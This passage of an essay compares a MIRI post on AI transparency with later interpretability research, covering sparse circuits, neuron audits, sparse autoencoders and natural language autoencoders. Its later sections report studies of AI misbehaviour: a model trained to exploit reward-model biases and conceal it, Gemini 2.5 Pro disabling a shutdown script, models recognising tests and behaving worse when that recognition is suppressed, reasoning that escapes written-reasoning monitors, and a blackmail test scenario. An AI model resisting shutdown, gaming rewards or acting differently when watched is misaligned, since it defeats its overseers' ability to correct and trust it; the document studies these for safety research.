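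Setting more of a model's weights to zero, with the total number fixed, made it less capable but easier to interpret, which is the trade-off Muehlhauser described. But making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret, so a more capable model is not always harder to understand.

The smaller circuits also helped the researchers find faults that an ordinary tester might have missed. In one task, the model had to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The researchers found that it averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and wrote two brackets if the average was high enough. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it write an unnecessary second bracket by putting an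 unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

The main problem is the amount of computation and labor required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar capability, both to train and to run, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. The circuits they explained by hand, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, each took a researcher about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still described it as challenging to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while leading models have many billions.

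Small circuits may not be easy to understand, so it is more direct to test whether anyone can describe what the individual weights do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model describe the text where this changed the predictions. They then tested the description on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied undid at least 75% of the increase in prediction error, restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the description applied to no more than half of the text.

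In the fairest comparison, between two models with the same design, 9.6% of the sparse model's non-zero weights reliably passed the test, compared with 1.5% of the ordinary model's. The OpenAI model reached 15%. Sparsity helps considerably, but most non-zero weights still have no short description that passes.

### Whether ordinary networks are already clear

If ordinary networks are easier to understand than people assumed, developers may not need to accept the drawbacks of sparse ones. For years, many researchers thought single neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

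Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an AI start-up, helped establish this view but later came to think it was mistaken. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

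Cammarata's result on InceptionV1 is more direct evidence about the trade-off. When researchers first studied the model, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with the same size and training data, but added changes that other developers had introduced to help deep layers learn better. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If others confirm this result, changes meant to improve capability also made the network easier to interpret.

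*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reported that Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how a model reaches its answers.

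Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier than telling apart two similar passages. In a harder test, the second model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activity token by token. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation of this kind would.

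Other groups have reached partly similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to find meaningful features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron contributes "John" when the model names either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's contribution to the output is consistent. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts.

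The researchers' choice of texts matters for safety, because a description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs where people most need it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) fairly asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still work on gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that the model has to learn on the spot.

The sparsity figures also came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the increase in error to the same 2.9%. In all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

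| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These tests suggest that larger models are harder to follow as a whole, even if their individual neurons make sense. Someone tracing one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model might have to account for 286,000 neurons and how they affect each other, whereas XCON's maintainers struggled with 6,200 rules that people had written. The tests don't measure whether the neurons make sense, and inneratom-ai has yet to test Cammarata's 90% estimate. Cammarata proposes having AI agents test explanations on a scale that people could not manage, which would leave people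 relying on the agents' work.

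## How the post compares with later interpretability research

Muehlhauser recommended finding ways to make opaque AI methods clearer, which is roughly what interpretability researchers now do. However, there is little evidence that the post influenced them.

### Who used the post

The roboticist Alan Winfield gave the clearest citation of the post in *Autonomous Systems and Safety* (2017), where he called it an "excellent essay" and quoted its lines on the tension between capability and transparency. Engineers have techniques for proving autopilots safe, but Winfield worried that nobody was applying them to medical AI or, he suspected, to driverless cars. Certification assumes that a system will never change, but learning changes it. A reader objected that developers can freeze a neural network before releasing it. Winfield agreed that this would solve the learning problem but said it would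 not explain why the network makes a given decision. He thought that problem might be insoluble for neural networks and that developers could avoid it by using other kinds of AI.

Winfield took from the post a claim for which Muehlhauser had little evidence. Winfield was also helping to draft P7001, a transparency standard planned by the engineering association IEEE, and a commenter credited him and Kay Firth-Butterfield with driving the project. In *The Infrastructure of Life 2*, his follow-up post on P7001, Winfield (2017) thanked colleagues at the IEEE and at a seminar on moral machines but did not mention Muehlhauser. The citation shows that someone working on the standard had read and liked the MIRI post, but not that the post shaped the standard.

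Researchers at the AI companies trace their interpretability work to people other than Muehlhauser. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates the field's early era to research on image models between 2014 and 2020. He names his co-founder Chris Olah as one of the first to study the insides of neural networks systematically.

Jacob Steinhardt gave Muehlhauser feedback on the post. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team thank him, among many others, for making some of their points earlier and influencing their thinking. This doesn't mean that the post's ideas reached DeepMind through him.

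### Extracting rules and exciting units

The MIRI post mentions two ways to find out what a neural network has learned. One, which Muehlhauser takes from a 2005 work by Taylor, is to extract rules that refer to concepts people already have, then analyse the rules for safety. He calls such methods "fairly primitive" and not yet widely applicable.

In a simple version, a researcher might take a network that controls a car's brakes and run it on 10,000 combinations of speed and distance to the next obstacle. A program would then look for a few short rules that reproduce the network's decisions, such as "brake if the obstacle is less than 20 metres away and the speed is over 30 km/h". Engineers can prove things about such rules, but if the rules match the network in only 9,950 of the 10,000 cases, what they prove may not hold for the network in the other 50 or in untested cases. Tacchella's proofs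 avoid this problem because they apply to the network itself.

The other technique, now usually called activation maximisation, is to look for the input that most activates a particular unit. Muehlhauser's example comes from lecture notes by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2011). The best input is easy to calculate for a unit in the first layer, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and becomes more active as the total rises. Suppose the unit has two inputs, with weights 3 and 4. Larger inputs would always activate it more, so the researcher fixes their overall size by requiring their squares to add up to 1. The best inputs are then 0.6 and 0.8, which are in proportion to the weights and give a total of 5, whereas inputs of 1 and 0 give only 3.

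If the inputs are the pixels of an image, the result is a picture of what the unit responds to most strongly. Deeper layers have no such formula, so researchers start with some image and repeatedly adjust it to activate the unit more. The main weakness of this method is that it may miss other things that activate the unit. For a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, it might produce only a cat.

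Ng applied activation maximisation to a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a few active units. This resembles later interpretability research less than the shared use of sparse autoencoders suggests. Ng used activation maximisation to understand an autoencoder trained on images, whereas later researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of another network in order to understand that network.

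Steinhardt came closer to this later use. According to MIRI's paraphrase of a January 2014 conversation, Muehlhauser worried that AI might learn concepts by a method people could not follow. Steinhardt replied that better "human-interpretability tools" could help with safety. He thought anything that makes predictions should in principle have "hooks" that people could use to interpret it, and that researchers already did this to some extent with autoencoders, "but maybe not enough". He discussed this only briefly and gave more attention to the difficulty of writing specifications.

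### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because so many neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers concluded that language models were storing more concepts than they had neurons, and called this superposition.

A model with only two internal numbers could, for example, store three concepts as directions on a flat surface, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the model's activations are (−1, 1.73), both numbers are active, but a single concept explains them, since they are about twice (−0.5, 0.87). A sparse autoencoder is meant to find such directions. It learns a large set of them, called features, and rebuilds each activation by adding a few together. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features.

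This produced some surprisingly specific features, including one for music genres that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Researchers could also strengthen a feature, and when they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

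Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and were disappointed with the results. They had judged their progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features. Perfect accuracy would have been a great result, but they did not know how useful it was to only reduce the error. When they turned to practical tasks, they expected classifiers built from a few features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but these mostly did not. Results were similarly poor when researchers tried to make models forget information.

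Sparse autoencoders were more useful when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. For example, they helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Nanda and colleagues concluded that for a specific question, it is usually better to collect and study examples, and they gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Others continued to work on them, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reported that members of its fellows programme were developing a new version.

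### How much depends on the interface

Muehlhauser's third open question is how much transparency depends on the user interface. According to a 1994 account he cites in a footnote to that question, the unclear interface of an American warship's Aegis missile system was partly to blame for the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. The case shows that a bad display can be deadly, but that display was meant to inform the crew about aircraft, while Muehlhauser's question is about interfaces that help people understand the system itself.

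Winfield's plans for P7001 suggest that the answer also depends on who needs to understand the system. He listed five groups who need transparency: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and wider society. An elderly person with a care robot should be able to ask why it just did something and get an answer they can understand. An investigator needs a log of what happened before the accident, and Winfield wanted to make it illegal to operate an autonomous system without a recorder like those on aircraft. A robot could meet one of these needs without meeting the other, so P7001 was supposed to set measurable levels of transparency for each group.

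Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are a more direct test of the question. They describe a model's activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call them a "convenient interface for interpretability" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. NLAs don't change the model under study, so any gain in transparency comes from the interface.

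### Turning activations into text

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The process works as follows.

1. Researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations at one point in the text and one layer of the network.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
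4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make fewer errors.

The researchers train both copies to minimise the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activations *h* and the reconstructed activations *ĥ*. This formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the reconstructions improved while the text turned into gibberish. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of text. This step alone captures about 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and the rest of the training raises it to 60–80%.

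The two copies could also have developed a private code that only looks like English. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether a description could predict the effect of changing the activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, edited related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. When the added difference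 was large enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". This worked only about half the time, but it is better evidence than a plausible description alone.

The most demanding test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about an invented study that listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the invented study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviour.

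Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help because they revealed individual quirks, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the reason behind them.

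This is a real improvement, though the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA also began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had already learned about the invented study. Auditors could do the same in a real audit, but an NLA made from a different model might do worse. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, simple searches worked well and NLAs added nothing. Reading every activation also becomes too expensive to be practical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

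### Readable but false

The descriptions contain many false statements. One NLA falsely described a text about Korean history as mentioning a particular historical source. General themes are more reliable than details, and a statement that recurs at several points in a text is more likely to be true. More training did not make false statements noticeably rarer.

Readers can check an NLA's claims about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check for its claims about the model's reasoning, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer is itself a black box and might infer things that the activations do not contain. This differs from the warship's display, which was confusing but started from recorded facts.

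*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which first appeared five months before NLAs, gives a broader reason for caution. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper argues that the field has similar problems, since many interpretability methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

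In one demonstration, the researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could predict from the activations, better than chance, whether a sentence was positive or negative. The model had no understanding of the reviews, but its activations carried information about the words. An NLA could mislead in the same way, by describing the text well while revealing little about what the model does with it.

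The paper recommends applying each method to a randomised copy of the network and checking that the real network gives a clearly stronger result. This catches the simplest errors, but it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations fit a trained network equally well, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. Large networks often have several mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour, so even changing the activations may not show which one the network normally uses. The rabbit experiment therefore shows that the description captured something that can influence the rhyme, but not that it fully explained how the model chose the rhyme.

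### Changing research agendas

In a 2018 update under Nate Soares's byline, MIRI described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent from the start. These would replace gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI expected that an AGI built on similar principles to the systems of the time would be too opaque to make safe.

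MIRI explicitly wanted to avoid a return to logic-based AI. It did not expect its methods to match ordinary machine learning in speed or efficiency, and Soares wrote that they would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not judge how promising the methods were. Developers still train the leading models by gradient descent. One reader, commenting on the DeepMind post, recalled the ideal of fundamental scientific progress that MIRI and a few others had pursued. The reader wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and various others no longer thought it plausible, and disagreed with them.

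Amodei's essay is about making existing methods easier to understand, and its reasoning is close to Muehlhauser's. Amodei argued that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can influence the order in which things are built, which is the idea behind differential technological development. He also wrote that opacity keeps AI out of many safety-critical settings. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that could reveal dishonesty or a drive for power, and he expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years. But he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so he called for more research and for export controls on chips, which might give researchers another year or two. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027.

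Since then, two of the leading teams have lowered their expectations for how much they will understand. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that DeepMind's team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is compatible with Anthropic's 2027 goal, because a tool may detect a problem without explaining the whole model.

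The shift also changes the purpose of transparency. In the common view, understanding a system makes stronger guarantees possible, ideally proofs. The newer agendas mostly use partial understanding to find particular faults, and finding some faults does not show that there are no others.

### What Muehlhauser did not foresee

In the 2014 conversation with Steinhardt, Muehlhauser imagined an AI that made its decisions in a small, formally verified core and used whatever methods worked for vision and movement. He thought that within a couple of decades such a core might be a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4. In today's leading systems, by contrast, the same large network interprets the situation and chooses what to do.

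Muehlhauser also does not anticipate models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people investigate a neural network without looking inside it. Nanda and colleagues used this written reasoning to study why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. The reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they did not need more elaborate tools.

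Monitors may not always be able to follow a model's thinking by reading its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, monitors will have to rely more on activations.

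Muehlhauser assumed that tests provide some confidence about how a system will behave in use, but recent models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Nanda and colleagues report that the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's activations associated with recognising tests. The perfect score was clearly misleading, though 8% may not be the rate in real use either, because subtracting the pattern only partly corrected for test recognition.

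Results from NLAs suggest that models may recognise tests more often than they say. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code, the NLA descriptions showed signs that the model recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data.

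The descriptions can't be checked directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurements changed as expected. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests tended to lower the figures, and strengthening the pattern associated with tests raised them. But the figures depend on an arbitrary counting rule. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as test-aware if even one description mentioned a test. In a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, awareness showed up less often in the descriptions than in the model's written reasoning.
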